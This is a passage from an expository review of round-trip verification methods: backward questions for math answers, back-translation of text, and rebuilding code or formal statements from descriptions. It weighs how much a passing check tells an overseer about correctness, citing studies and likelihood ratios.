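How the researchers posed the backward problem made a large difference. When GPT-3.5 Turbo first rewrote the GSM8K problem as an ordinary question about an unknown x, its success rate rose from 10.8% to 36.1%. When it also wrote a program that passed equations to algebra software, the rate reached 48.7%. All the answers it was given were correct, so the share of right answers that failed the check fell from 89% to 51% only because the backward step improved. Current models are much better at school mathematics, but an overseer can measure the same failure rate for any model by running the backward step on questions with known answers.

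Writing a whole question for a given answer can go wrong even when the model has learned the relevant facts. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 language models answers to trivia questions and asked them to write a question that each answer would fit. The models were much worse at this than at answering questions when the answer was a number, but slightly better when it was text.

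The researchers then had the models answer the invalid questions the models had written. Often the models answered correctly, and so contradicted the answer they had started from. Suppose someone asks a model how many innings there are in a standard baseball game, and it correctly replies "nine". Working backwards from "nine", it writes "How many planets orbit the Sun?", and then answers that question with "eight". Both answers are correct, and the round trip fails because the answer to the question it wrote isn't "nine".

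### Inferring the whole question

Most questions contain no number to hide, so Jiang and colleagues tried hiding a word, in a task where the model joins the last letters of several names. For "Whitney Erika Tj Benito", the answer is "yajo". The method hides "Erika" and asks the model to choose between that name and a scrambled version of it. Accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 81.4% for a majority vote. The method works here because the answer contains the last letter of the hidden name. The researchers acknowledge that choosing which word to hide is harder for general-knowledge questions.

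A looser check works for any question. A model is given only the answer and writes the question that the answer seems to address. A person or another model then compares that question with the original. If they match, the answer at least addresses the question that was asked.

An answer can be wrong even if the question can be recovered from it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and a model replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A reader can reconstruct the question from that reply as easily as from the correct one, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The check passes both, so its likelihood ratio for this mistake is 1, and a pass is no evidence that the model named the right city. The check would catch a reply about the capital of Austria or the population of Australia. It might also reject the single word "Canberra", which is correct but could answer many questions.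 The check therefore tests relevance more than truth, and it favours answers that restate the question.

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *CCQA*, used this kind of check to help small models, with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. Each model writes five solutions to a question. If at least three agree, their answer stands. If not, a separate model writes a question from each solution, including its reasoning, and the solution whose question is most similar to the original wins. The similarity score is

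0.4 × BLEU + 0.6 × cosine similarity

BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. Cosine similarity compares lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text.

Two of the small models often produced irrelevant text when Kim and Yoon asked them to do the backward step, writing a question from a solution. The researchers therefore trained another small model, Flan-T5, for this step, using questions and answers from the training portions of three of their six benchmarks.

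They compared the check with a majority vote for eight models on the six benchmarks, making 48 comparisons. The check improved accuracy in 36, made no difference in seven and reduced it in five. The average gain was about 0.9 points. On GSM8K, the votes were split on 36% of questions, averaged across models. On those questions, the majority vote was right 19.2% of the time, and the solution the check picked as the best match was still right only 22.1% of the time.

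The largest gain on split votes came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 36.9% to 48.0%, about what a coin toss would achieve. Five yes-or-no votes always produce a majority of at least three, so a split can occur only if some responses were neither yes nor no. Much of the gain may therefore have come from avoiding unusable responses.

The check can miss arithmetic errors, as one of Kim and Yoon's examples illustrates. Marco and his father pick 30 pounds of strawberries together, and his father's strawberries weigh 11 pounds. The solution repeats these facts, subtracts 11 from 30 and gets 19. From this, the trained model reconstructs the original question almost exactly. If the solution had ended with "30 − 11 = 21", it would still have contained everything needed to reconstruct the question. The check is better suited to catching a solution that misstates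 a number from the question or leaves out a fact.

It is also possible to score an answer without writing out a new question. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters to predict each token from the tokens after it, not from those before it. Such a reverse model can start from an answer a and calculate how probable the original question q was:

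log Pr(q given a) = Σᵢ log Pr(qᵢ given qᵢ₊₁, …, qₙ, a)

The q's are the tokens of the question, and a higher total means the answer predicts the question better. Yin and colleagues used this score to help rank an ordinary model's candidate solutions, and reported better results on mathematical problems. The score makes finer distinctions than a verdict of "same question" or "different question". But an answer that repeats the question tends to score well even if its conclusion is false, and the replies naming Sydney and Canberra would probably get similar scores.

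### Unsolved questions

The looser check was tested hardest on questions that nobody had answered. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 500 of about 3 million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Most were about mathematics or science, but some asked for help identifying half-remembered stories. Because there was no answer key, the researchers built a series of automatic checks to decide which of the models' answers experts should review.

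In the first check, a model infers a question from the answer and compares it with the original. It is instructed to judge whether the answer is "relevant to the original question and touches the core of the question", not whether it is true. In the second check, the model looks for errors of fact and logic, and in the third it judges whether the answer is completely correct. In the standard version, a model called o3 runs each check three times, and an answer must pass every time.

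Nie and colleagues tested this on answers to about 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. About 13% of the answers were right. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Check | Right answers that passed | Passing answers that were right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, once | 50.0% | 22.0% | 1.9 |
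| All three checks, once each | 42.0% | 24.0% | 2.1 |
| Correctness, three times | 24.6% | 29.1% | 2.7 |
| All three checks, three times each | 34.4% | 31.0% | 3.0 |
| All three checks, three times each, by two models | 24.6% | 40.0% | 4.5 |

Nie and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the question-recovery check alone. The closest comparison is between the correctness check alone and all three checks together, where the likelihood ratio rises only from 1.9 to 2.1, or from 2.7 to 3.0 with repetition. These differences are so small that they could be due to chance, and the check for errors of fact and logic may account for some of them. Adding a second model helped more than adding the other two checks.

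There is also indirect evidence that question recovery lets most wrong answers through. When the researchers applied the three checks to the unsolved questions, very few answers from the two strongest models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed the first check, question recovery. The later checks rejected most of the rest, and only 15% of o3-pro's answers and 5% of Gemini's passed all three. Weaker models' answers failed the first check more often. Strong models rarely misunderstand what a question is about, so a test of relevance rejects few of their answers.

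Answers to 144 of the 500 questions passed all the checks. Human experts, some of whom had asked the questions, could assess 91 of these and found correct answers to 10. The true share may be higher, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The best model, o3-pro, had four correct answers among the 46 that the experts assessed. A common fault was citing publications that do not exist.

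Some of the rejected answers matched their questions very closely. One person was looking for a story from the 1970s in which a man wakes to find society has collapsed. o3-pro named Wilson Tucker's *The Year of the Quiet Sun* and went through the description point by point, so a reader could reconstruct most of the question from the answer. The book was apparently the right one, but the reviewers marked the answer incorrect because it included invented details, such as the book's length. Another question was whether there is a faster way to find the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues if their sizes are already known. The answer from o4-mini, which the reviewer called a "long winded way of saying 'I don't know,'" discussed the problem at length without solving it.

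Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used the same three checks to select training data. They started with Qwen3, a family of models whose weights are public, and a large set of questions without answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and ran each check on them five times. The researchers then trained it on the solutions that had passed every time. (Rewarding a model directly for a successful reconstruction is a different technique, with its own risks.)

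With the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for American school students, and from 39.3% to 46.0% on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The average gain was 8.4 points. The paper's abstract gives 16.7 because it adds the two gains. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at programming tasks, while training on filtered solutions improved it.

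When Lee and Liang replaced the three checks with simply asking the model whether the solution was correct, the average gain in mathematics was 4.9 points. The larger gain from the three checks does not show that recovering the question helped, because the other two checks may have contributed. The three checks also use 20 model calls per solution, compared with five for the simple question, which gives them more chances to reject a bad solution.

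The same checks can instead select an answer each time someone asks a question. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this worked almost as well as training, scoring 68.0% on AIME 2026 and 45.3% on the tournament problems. But it took up to 168 model calls per problem, compared with one for the trained model.

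## Translating a text out and back

Suppose a clinic uses a machine to translate a patient leaflet into a language that none of its staff can read. The staff can check the translation by having a system that has not seen the original translate it back into English, then comparing the two English texts. If "two tablets a day" comes back as "two tablets an hour", at least one of the translations is wrong. The staff need neither a bilingual colleague nor a *reference translation*, a trusted translation to compare the machine's version with.

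Survey researchers have long used this method to make sure that a questionnaire asks the same thing in different countries. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) credits a 1970 paper by Richard Brislin with establishing it. Machine translation made round trips almost free, but a 2005 study by Harold Somers turned many researchers against them. Somers measured quality mainly with BLEU, the score for shared word sequences described earlier. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on translated manuals for farm machinery, he found almost no correlation between the scores of forward translations and those of round trips.

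Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, note that Somers recognized how much his result depended on such scores and wanted to repeat the work with human raters. Milam Aiken and Mina Park used human raters in 2010 and found that the quality of round-trip translations correlated positively with that of one-way translations.

### Bad translations that come back well

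A word-for-word translation often translates back into the original sentence, even when it is wrong. If a system translates "It's raining cats and dogs" into German as "Es regnet Katzen und Hunde", the German makes little sense, but it comes back as the original sentence. The proper German phrase, "Es regnet in Strömen", might come back as "It's pouring with rain". A score based on shared words would rate the bad translation above the good one. A reader who compares meanings would accept both, so a pass is equally likely for either translation, a likelihood ratio of 1 for this mistake. Somers made the same point with the idiom "tit for tat".

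A system can also return the text untranslated. The back-translator then has nothing to change, so the two English texts match perfectly. Crone and colleagues found this in English–German translations, mostly in sentences full of names and titles. An overseer who knows no German can spot the copying by comparing the output with the original, but a copy is not always a mistake. "University of California" can reasonably stay in English, and human raters gave the copied sentences widely varying scores.

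Sometimes the translation is in the wrong language. Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022), in *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, found that many translations meant to be in Kalaallisut, the language of Greenland, were in Danish, and many meant to be in Sanskrit were in Hindi. A back-translator that handles Danish can produce good English from a text that a reader of Kalaallisut may not understand.

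Back-translation can hide grammatical errors. The Finnish sentence "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" has the wrong ending on the word for Thailand, but it still translates as "We were supposed to go to Thailand". *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) includes the sentence in a grammar test, and three of the five language models tested on it missed the error. A back-translator can also restore content that the translation left out. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example of a translation that shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim" and a back-translator that restores the full name.

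A back-translator can also make a good translation look bad. Bapna and colleagues had a reference translation of "I believe a lion is stronger than a tiger" in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. Their model translated it back into English as a claim that a lion would be stronger than "a miniature crocodile". An overseer who saw only the two English sentences would have rejected the correct Dhivehi translation.

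### Comparing meanings instead of words

By 2020, language models could score how similar two sentences were in meaning, even when the wording differed. In an example from Moon and colleagues, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". Out of 1,997 round trips, BLEU ranked this one 1,947th, while BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in context, ranked it 1,033rd.

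They tested both kinds of score on systems from a 2019 translation competition, where people had rated the translations. They used Google Translate to translate the text back. The table shows how well round-trip scores matched human ratings for translations out of English. The last column gives the share of pairs of single-sentence translations in which the one people preferred also had the higher BERTScore.

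| English into | Systems | Correlation across systems, BLEU | Correlation across systems, BERTScore | Single sentences, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 60% |
| Kazakh | 11 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 79% |
| Czech | 11 | −0.63 | 0.47 | 53% |
| Chinese | 12 | −0.60 | 0.07 | 53% |
| Average of all eight languages | | 0.22 | 0.65 | 63% |

The percentages come from the published statistic, Kendall's τ. If C comparisons agree with the human preference and D disagree, then

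τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

so the share that agree is (1 + τ)/2. For German, τ was 0.194, which gives about 60%. If an overseer has two German translations of a sentence and no idea which is better, a higher round-trip score has a likelihood ratio of only 60/40, or 1.5. Single sentences are hard to judge even with a reference translation, though. A score that compared the German directly with a reference agreed with people 66% of the time.

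A measure this weak on single sentences can still rank whole systems well, because random errors average out. Suppose one system scores 2 points higher than another on average, and the difference varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the better system scores higher on only 54% of sentences. Over 1,000 sentences, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to 20/√1000, or about 0.6 points, and the better system has the higher average more than 99.9% of the time.

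Systematic errors don't average out. If one system translates idioms word for word and another translates them properly, a score based on shared words will tend to favour the first, however many idioms the test contains. A similar error probably explains the negative figures for Czech and Chinese, where the systems that people rated worse tended to have higher round-trip BLEU scores.

Ranking is also easier when the systems differ a lot, as they did for Kazakh. When Moon and colleagues kept only the best few systems for each language, the correlations generally moved towards zero or below. Correlations for scores based on reference translations also fell, though more steadily.

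Crone and colleagues tested round trips on single sentences, using a different set of 7,000 English–German translations and again using Google Translate to translate back. The correlation with human ratings was 0.05 for BLEU and between 0.07 and 0.11 for four measures of meaning. For English–Chinese, where they tried only one of those four measures, it was 0.25.

The human ratings were not entirely reliable either. A sentence about traditional religious beliefs before 1890 was translated as the nonsensical "Wakan Tanka ist ein Wakan Tanka Wakan Tanka". Raters gave it 87 out of 100 on average, while its round-trip score was very low. Some of the disagreement between the ratings and the round-trip scores therefore comes from the raters' mistakes, though nobody has measured how much.

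### A test on 30 languages

Round trips are most tempting for languages with few reference translations. Bapna and colleagues, a team at Google, were building a system for more than 1,000 languages and could not collect references for all of them. They translated English sentences into each language and back, then compared the results with the originals using chrF, which measures shared sequences of characters. To keep copied text and output in the wrong language from scoring well, they used a language identification program and left out any sentence whose translation it identified as being in the wrong language.

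For 30 languages they did have references, so they could check whether languages with better round trips also had better translations. They also tried a stricter score, the first score multiplied by the share of translations in the right language. A language with a first score of 60 and half its translations in the right language would get 30.

| Treatment of wrong-language output | Models | Correlation with quality out of English | Correlation with quality into English |
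|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | all | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Left out | smaller, distilled models only | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Penalised | all | 0.12 | −0.28 |

The correlations were moderate once the team left out the wrong-language output. The weak and negative correlations were for the stricter score. Bapna and colleagues attribute them to mistakes by the language-identification program, which was meant to catch false acceptances. For example, it often labelled Bosnian as Croatian, which lowered Bosnian's score even though the two are often indistinguishable in writing.

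The quality measure, chrF, was also imperfect because its scores are hard to compare across languages. Translations into Tigrinya scored 22.0 against the references, but human raters gave them 5.4 out of 6. Translations into Bhojpuri scored 42.4, but raters gave them 2.3. The Bhojpuri output was often close to corrupted Hindi, which shares many character sequences with Bhojpuri. Different people rated each language, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable either, but the gap between them is large.

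These results support the paper's warning that a low score probably means a poor translation, while a high one "may well mean something other than high quality". They don't show that round trips are useless for such languages.

### Round trips as a test of current models

Two benchmarks from 2026 use round trips to compare the multilingual ability of recent language models. Skorobogat and colleagues built LiT (Lost in Translation), and Burkert and colleagues at the language company RWS built M-GATE. In each benchmark, the same model translates the text out and back, and other language models judge whether the meaning stayed the same. A "configuration" in the table is a model with a particular reasoning setting.

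| | LiT | M-GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Route | English through four languages in turn, then back | English to one language and back |
| Languages | eight chains, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic | 29, from German to Fijian and Dzongkha |
| English texts | 200 | 100 |
| Models | 22 configurations | 53 models in 82 configurations |
| Judges | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, averaged |
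| Correlation with people | 0.94 with users' ratings of six configurations | 0.78 with three linguists' scores for 300 round trips |

The judge in LiT deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if it scores 80 or above. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97.0% of texts on chains of widely used languages but 59.2% on the two chains that included languages with little training data. The next best model passed 32.0% on those two chains. The judges in M-GATE score each round trip from 1 to 5 against a written statement of the meaning that should survive. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian on M-GATE's 50 hardest texts.

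The correlation of 0.94 comes from a smaller experiment than the main benchmark. Skorobogat and colleagues took three models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, and sent texts on simple round trips through seven major languages, such as French and Japanese. They compared the resulting ranking of the six model setups with ratings from LMArena, a website where users vote on models' answers. With six items, a rank correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbours. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings would match as well or better, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the result covers only three underlying models, and LMArena's users vote on answers to requests of many kinds. The result is evidence that round trips can rank models by how useful people find them, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular translation is right.

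M-GATE's figure of 0.78 concerns individual texts, but the linguists saw only the English original, the English that came back and the statement of the intended meaning, not the translation in between. Their agreement with the judges shows that language models can compare two English texts much as experts do. If an idiom had been translated too literally into German but had come back as perfect English, the linguists and the judges would all have given it full marks. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel out.

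Skorobogat and colleagues argue that Somers's criticism largely doesn't apply to current models. They ran 60 extra texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and confusing syntax through the same eight chains, and the models ranked in much the same order as before. They also read examples and concluded that strong models tend to keep awkward phrasing when translating back, because they follow the instruction to translate faithfully.

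That is a fair answer to the worry that a back-translator will hide mistakes by correcting them. It doesn't help with idioms translated word for word, because a faithful translation of "Es regnet Katzen und Hunde" gives back the original English. The matching rankings don't settle the question either, since they compare one set of round trips with another.

Neural systems can still copy text instead of translating it, despite the paper's claim that modern ones no longer do so as older ones did. The neural model built by Bapna and colleagues copied 62% of common single words when translating into English, but only about 1% when translating out of it. Single words are unusually hard, and newer models may do better, but checking for copies takes almost no effort.

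### The choice of back-translator

The choice of back-translator also affects the results. Moon and colleagues scored the same 22 English–German systems with eight different back-translators. With BLEU, the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. With BERTScore, which compares meanings, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, so the choice mattered less. The weakest back-translator, a model whose training they had stopped early, gave the lowest correlation with both metrics.

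Systems from Microsoft and Facebook translated German into English about equally well, but round trips through Microsoft's matched the human ratings better, so something besides translation quality also mattered. Moon and colleagues suggest that back-translators trained only on the competition's data, as Facebook's was, may have repaired more faults, the way "Kim" became "Kim Jong Un" again.

In that experiment, each back-translator translated back the output of all 22 systems, so differences between the systems' scores came from their forward translations. LiT and M-GATE instead measure both directions at once, which suits a benchmark meant to find the model that handles a language best overall. An overseer checking one translation does better with a back-translator from a different developer, which is less likely to share the forward model's errors. A second back-translator can help locate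 a failure, because if one returns "tiger" and the other "miniature crocodile", at least one back-translation is wrong.

Studies of people using round trips have had mixed results. In a study of 52 machine translation users, described in *INVAR-Agri*, seeing a back-translation made users more confident but did not improve their translations. In a study with physicians, back-translation exposed a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than did quality estimation, an automatic prediction of how good a translation is. Round trips are well suited to catching a wrong dose, because a competent back-translator will reproduce the wrong number and anyone can compare it with the original.

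## Round trips through program code and formal mathematics

Someone has to judge whether a leaflet translated from English into another language and back still means the same thing, but a computer can compare two programs by running them. If the original program and the one that comes back from the round trip give the same outputs for the same inputs, they probably do the same job, however different their code looks. Logical formulas can be compared even more strictly, because software can sometimes prove that two of them are equivalent.

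A machine can make these comparisons only between formal objects, though, such as the original and returned code in a trip that starts with code. A trip that starts with an English request returns English, so somebody has to compare two texts again.

### Describing code and rebuilding it

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) took working programs that came with unit tests, which are small checks that code behaves as it should. They selected a few lines from each program and had a model describe them in at most 128 characters. They then replaced the lines with the description, written as a comment, and had the same model write the missing code. The round trip succeeded if the program passed its tests again. They did this with three descriptions, and the share that led to working code was the *round-trip correctness*.

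In one example, a function returns only the items in a list that have not appeared recently. It keeps the latest items in a fixed-size window and counts how often each one occurs there. When the window is full, the selected lines lower the count for the oldest item. The model's first description did not say that the window must be full, so the code rebuilt from it tried to remove an item from an empty window. The second description included the condition, and its code passed. The third described a different calculation. The score was therefore 1/3.

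Some code is easy to guess without any description. A function called "is_palindrome" almost certainly tests whether a text reads the same backwards. To correct for this, Allamanis and colleagues ran the backward step again with an uninformative comment and subtracted the result:

forward lift = pass rate with the description − pass rate with "TODO: Implement."

The table shows results for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The third column follows from the published scores.

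| Model | Passed with its own description | Passed without one | Forward lift | Solved from the human-written task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 | 19.5% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8 | 37.6% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 | 63.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 | 75.6% |

PaLM 2-S* and Gemini Nano 2 have nearly the same round-trip score, but Nano 2 did almost as well without a description, so its score is mostly evidence that it can guess code rather than describe it.

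Across the seven models tested, all now old, the round-trip score correlated at 0.96 with the share of tasks solved from human-written instructions. As with translation, a round trip can rank models well without an answer key.

The tests can be too lenient. The researchers sampled lines from real open-source projects and found they could delete about 40% of the samples without any test failing. They discarded those samples, since any replacement would have passed. Even good tests cover only some inputs. The round trip also doesn't show that the original program does what its users want, because an accurate description of a bug leads to rebuilt code with the same bug.

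### What rebuilt code reveals about a summary

A round trip can also grade a single code summary. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) gives the summary to a separate model, which writes a function from it. It then runs the original and rebuilt functions on automatically generated inputs and counts how often their outputs match. The method needs no existing tests, and a summary that is wrong only in unusual cases can get a slightly lower score instead of failing.

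Two of the researchers compared pairs of summaries of the same function and agreed on which was more correct in 84 of 100 pairs. SONAR gave the higher score to the summary they preferred in 96% of those pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored each summary after reading it and the code, favored the same summary as the researchers in 51% and 60%. Part of that gap may come from tied scores, which would count as misses. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than either judge, did the rebuilding, so running the code evidently helped.

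Dristi and Dwyer also have three models each write three versions of the code from the same summary. If all nine look alike, the summary probably dictates how to write the code instead of explaining what it does. Gemini 2.5 Flash often wrote such summaries, listing the function's steps one by one and reusing words from the code. These summaries make the function easy to rebuild, but they come close to copying it. Allamanis and colleagues had warned that a model could get a perfect score by repeating its input, especially after training on that score.

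SONAR has no equivalent of the forward lift. The model that rebuilds the code sees the function's name and the names and types of its inputs. About a third of the functions come from HumanEval, where these details often reveal the task. A vague summary of "is_palindrome" could therefore score perfectly, and the name might lead the model to ignore a mistake in the summary. This matters less when comparing two summaries of the same function, because the model sees the same names and types for both.

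### Starting from an English request

An overseer more often has the opposite problem of checking whether a formal answer matches a request in English. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) had models turn English sentences about Java programs into assertions, which are conditions a computer can check while a program runs. They then had each assertion translated back into English, and a model compared the result with the original sentence clause by clause and scored the match.

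One sentence specified that after an element is inserted into a list at any valid position, or index, the list should hold the new element there. One candidate assertion required the index to be less than the list's old size, which wrongly excludes adding an element at the very end. This error showed up in the back-translation, and the comparison gave it a score of 0.525. Another candidate was translated back as saying that the element at that index "equals the inserted element", and it scored a perfect 1.0. Yet it failed when the researchers ran it, because its equality test could not handle an empty value (null in Java). The back-translation hid this flaw because the English word "equals" covers both tests that can handle null and tests that can't.

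Liu and colleagues therefore combined the comparison with automatic testing. On 416 tasks, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's returned assertions that were correct rose from 75.0% to 91.6%. The number of correct assertions rose only from 312 to 315, so nearly all of the improvement came from withholding assertions on about 72 tasks. Withholding is useful to an overseer who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

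The method did much worse on 66 sentences that were deliberately wrong about the program. Qwen2.5-Coder's returned assertions matched the sentence in only 5 of 22 cases. The researchers suggest that models tend to write assertions that look valid. A programmer who writes a mistaken requirement may therefore get back an assertion that corrects the mistake without telling them.

### A true theorem that is not the intended one

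Proof checkers such as Lean check every step of a proof instead of relying on sampled inputs, so they seem to avoid the problem of incomplete tests. But they confirm only that the proof establishes a particular formal statement. They can't check whether that statement matches what its author meant.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary points, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive.) For a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K, the conclusion should be

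there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

A model might instead write

for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

The intended version requires a single x with f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y, but the altered version lets x depend on y, so choosing x = y proves it. The altered version also holds for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where there is no maximum. Lean accepts the altered statement and its proof, and both are correct, but they do not establish the extreme value theorem.

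Back-translation catches this mistake if the translator is literal, because the result, "for every point in K, some point in K has a value at least as high", is plainly not a claim about a maximum. But a translator given a continuous function and a compact set may recognize the famous theorem and write "f attains its maximum on K". The round trip then returns the original sentence, and the overseer misses the mistake.

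Another version in the paper has the right conclusion but omits the requirement that K is nonempty. This makes it false, because an empty set has no point at which a maximum could occur. Even a literal back-translation is likely to miss the error, because the English sentence doesn't mention nonempty sets either. The false version comes back almost word for word, while the correct version comes back with an extra condition that a strict reader might object to. Trying to prove the statements gives the opposite results. Lean cannot prove the version without the nonempty requirement, but it easily proves the one with the altered conclusion.

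Mohammad and Sheikh tested several checks on more than 2,000 pairs of English and Lean statements. They had deliberately put errors in many of the Lean statements, for example by reordering "for every" and "there is" or by dropping a condition. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Check | Wrong statements caught | Right statements rejected | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
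|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement as well formed | 11.4% | 2.0% | 1.1 |
| An automatic prover can prove it | 41.2% | 3.0% | 1.6 |
| Back-translation | 58.9% | 3.0% | 2.4 |
| A language model compares the two directly | 63.3% | 3.0% | 2.6 |
| Comparing consequences | 89.6% | 3.0% | 9.3 |

Back-translation caught 66% of errors in the order of "for every" and "there is", but only 40% of type errors, such as treating one kind of number as another. Overall, it did slightly worse than having a model read both statements side by side, and it cost twice as much.

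The last row is the paper's own method. A model lists things that should or should not follow from the English statement, and Lean tests whether they follow from the formal one. The results are impressive, but the method has a logical weakness. Any two provable statements imply each other, because a proof of "A implies B" can ignore A and just prove B. The paper's definition of a faithful statement relies on provable equivalence, so the trivial version of the extreme value theorem would count as faithful. The method can distinguish the trivial version from the real theorem only because it limits each query to 30 seconds and a restricted set of proof techniques. A stronger prover could make it worse at detecting such differences.

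### Statements that compile

Wrong statements are fairly common. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well formed, and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for preserving the meaning. On a separate sample of 59 translations, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

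The best of the eight was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and see the compiler's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but were faithful for only 57.7%. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test of meaning, and a majority confirmed that 54 were wrong.

The error messages caused much of this gap. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 were judged faithful. With the error messages alone, it produced 203 that compiled, of which 127 were judged faithful, so the number that compiled but were not judged faithful rose from 9 to 76. The messages increased the number of faithful translations, but they also helped the model repair unfaithful ones until Lean accepted them.

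One of the rejected translations contains an error that the word "inverse" can hide. The textbook says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version has the same conditions and conclusion, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so that the operation always returns something. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. A back-translator would naturally read the symbol as "inverse" and return the textbook's sentence. The human reviewers, who saw the Lean code, gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

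As a translator improves, a larger share of a judge's rejections are wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. It rejected 54 of their compiling translations, but two newer models reviewed these more closely and classified only four as translation errors. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are bad, but only 8% are correct when 1% are bad. An overseer who keeps an old judge for a new model may therefore spend most of their time investigating false alarms.

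### Letting a solver compare the formulas

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried to make the comparison without language models. They worked with 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates each rule into a logical formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver, a program that searches for situations satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for any situation in which the two formulas disagree. If it proves there is none, the rule passes.

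Equivalence between formulas is more informative for traffic rules than for theorems. Any two theorems are equivalent because both are always true, but a traffic rule is met in some situations and broken in others, so two formulas that agree in every possible situation express the same rule.

The trouble is that the solver never sees the original rule. Write y₁ for the first formula, B for the translation back into English and F for the translation of that English into logic. The check is whether

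F(B(y₁)) is equivalent to y₁.

If B and F both work perfectly, this holds for *any* y₁, right or wrong. Suppose a rule requires buses and trucks to stop at a crossing, and the first formula leaves out the trucks. The back-translation then covers only buses, the second formula does too, and the solver confirms that the formulas are equivalent. The paper acknowledges that such an omission would pass, but other errors can pass too, because the check mainly tests the translations made after the first formula. Better translators make it easier for a wrong first formula to pass.

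A pass can still be evidence, because a rule confusing enough to cause errors on the way back has probably caused errors on the way out too. The results from Amrollahi and colleagues suggest that this evidence is weak. They ran the rules through Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and 258 of 453 attempts passed on the first try. A smaller language model then compared each original rule with its back-translation. It labelled the two unrelated or contradictory in 15.1% of the attempts that passed and 24.1% of those that failed. If these labels were correct, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be only about 1.3. The labels are unreliable on legal text, so the true ratio could be higher.

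One of the researchers, who has formal training in the subject, also judged 25 of Claude's first formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, but 8 of the 11 that had failed were faithful too, as one would expect if most failures happen on the return journey. The four unfaithful formulas each had one detail wrong, and none was badly wrong.

When a rule failed, a model diagnosed which translation step had gone wrong and redid it, up to three times. This raised the number of passes from 258 to 378. The smaller model still flagged 15.1% of passes, so the repairs did not visibly lower the quality of what passed.

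Comparing the original rule with its back-translation is still the useful check for an overseer, because only that comparison could reveal the missing trucks. A person can do it in a few seconds for a single rule.

### Adding numbers and looking for contradictions

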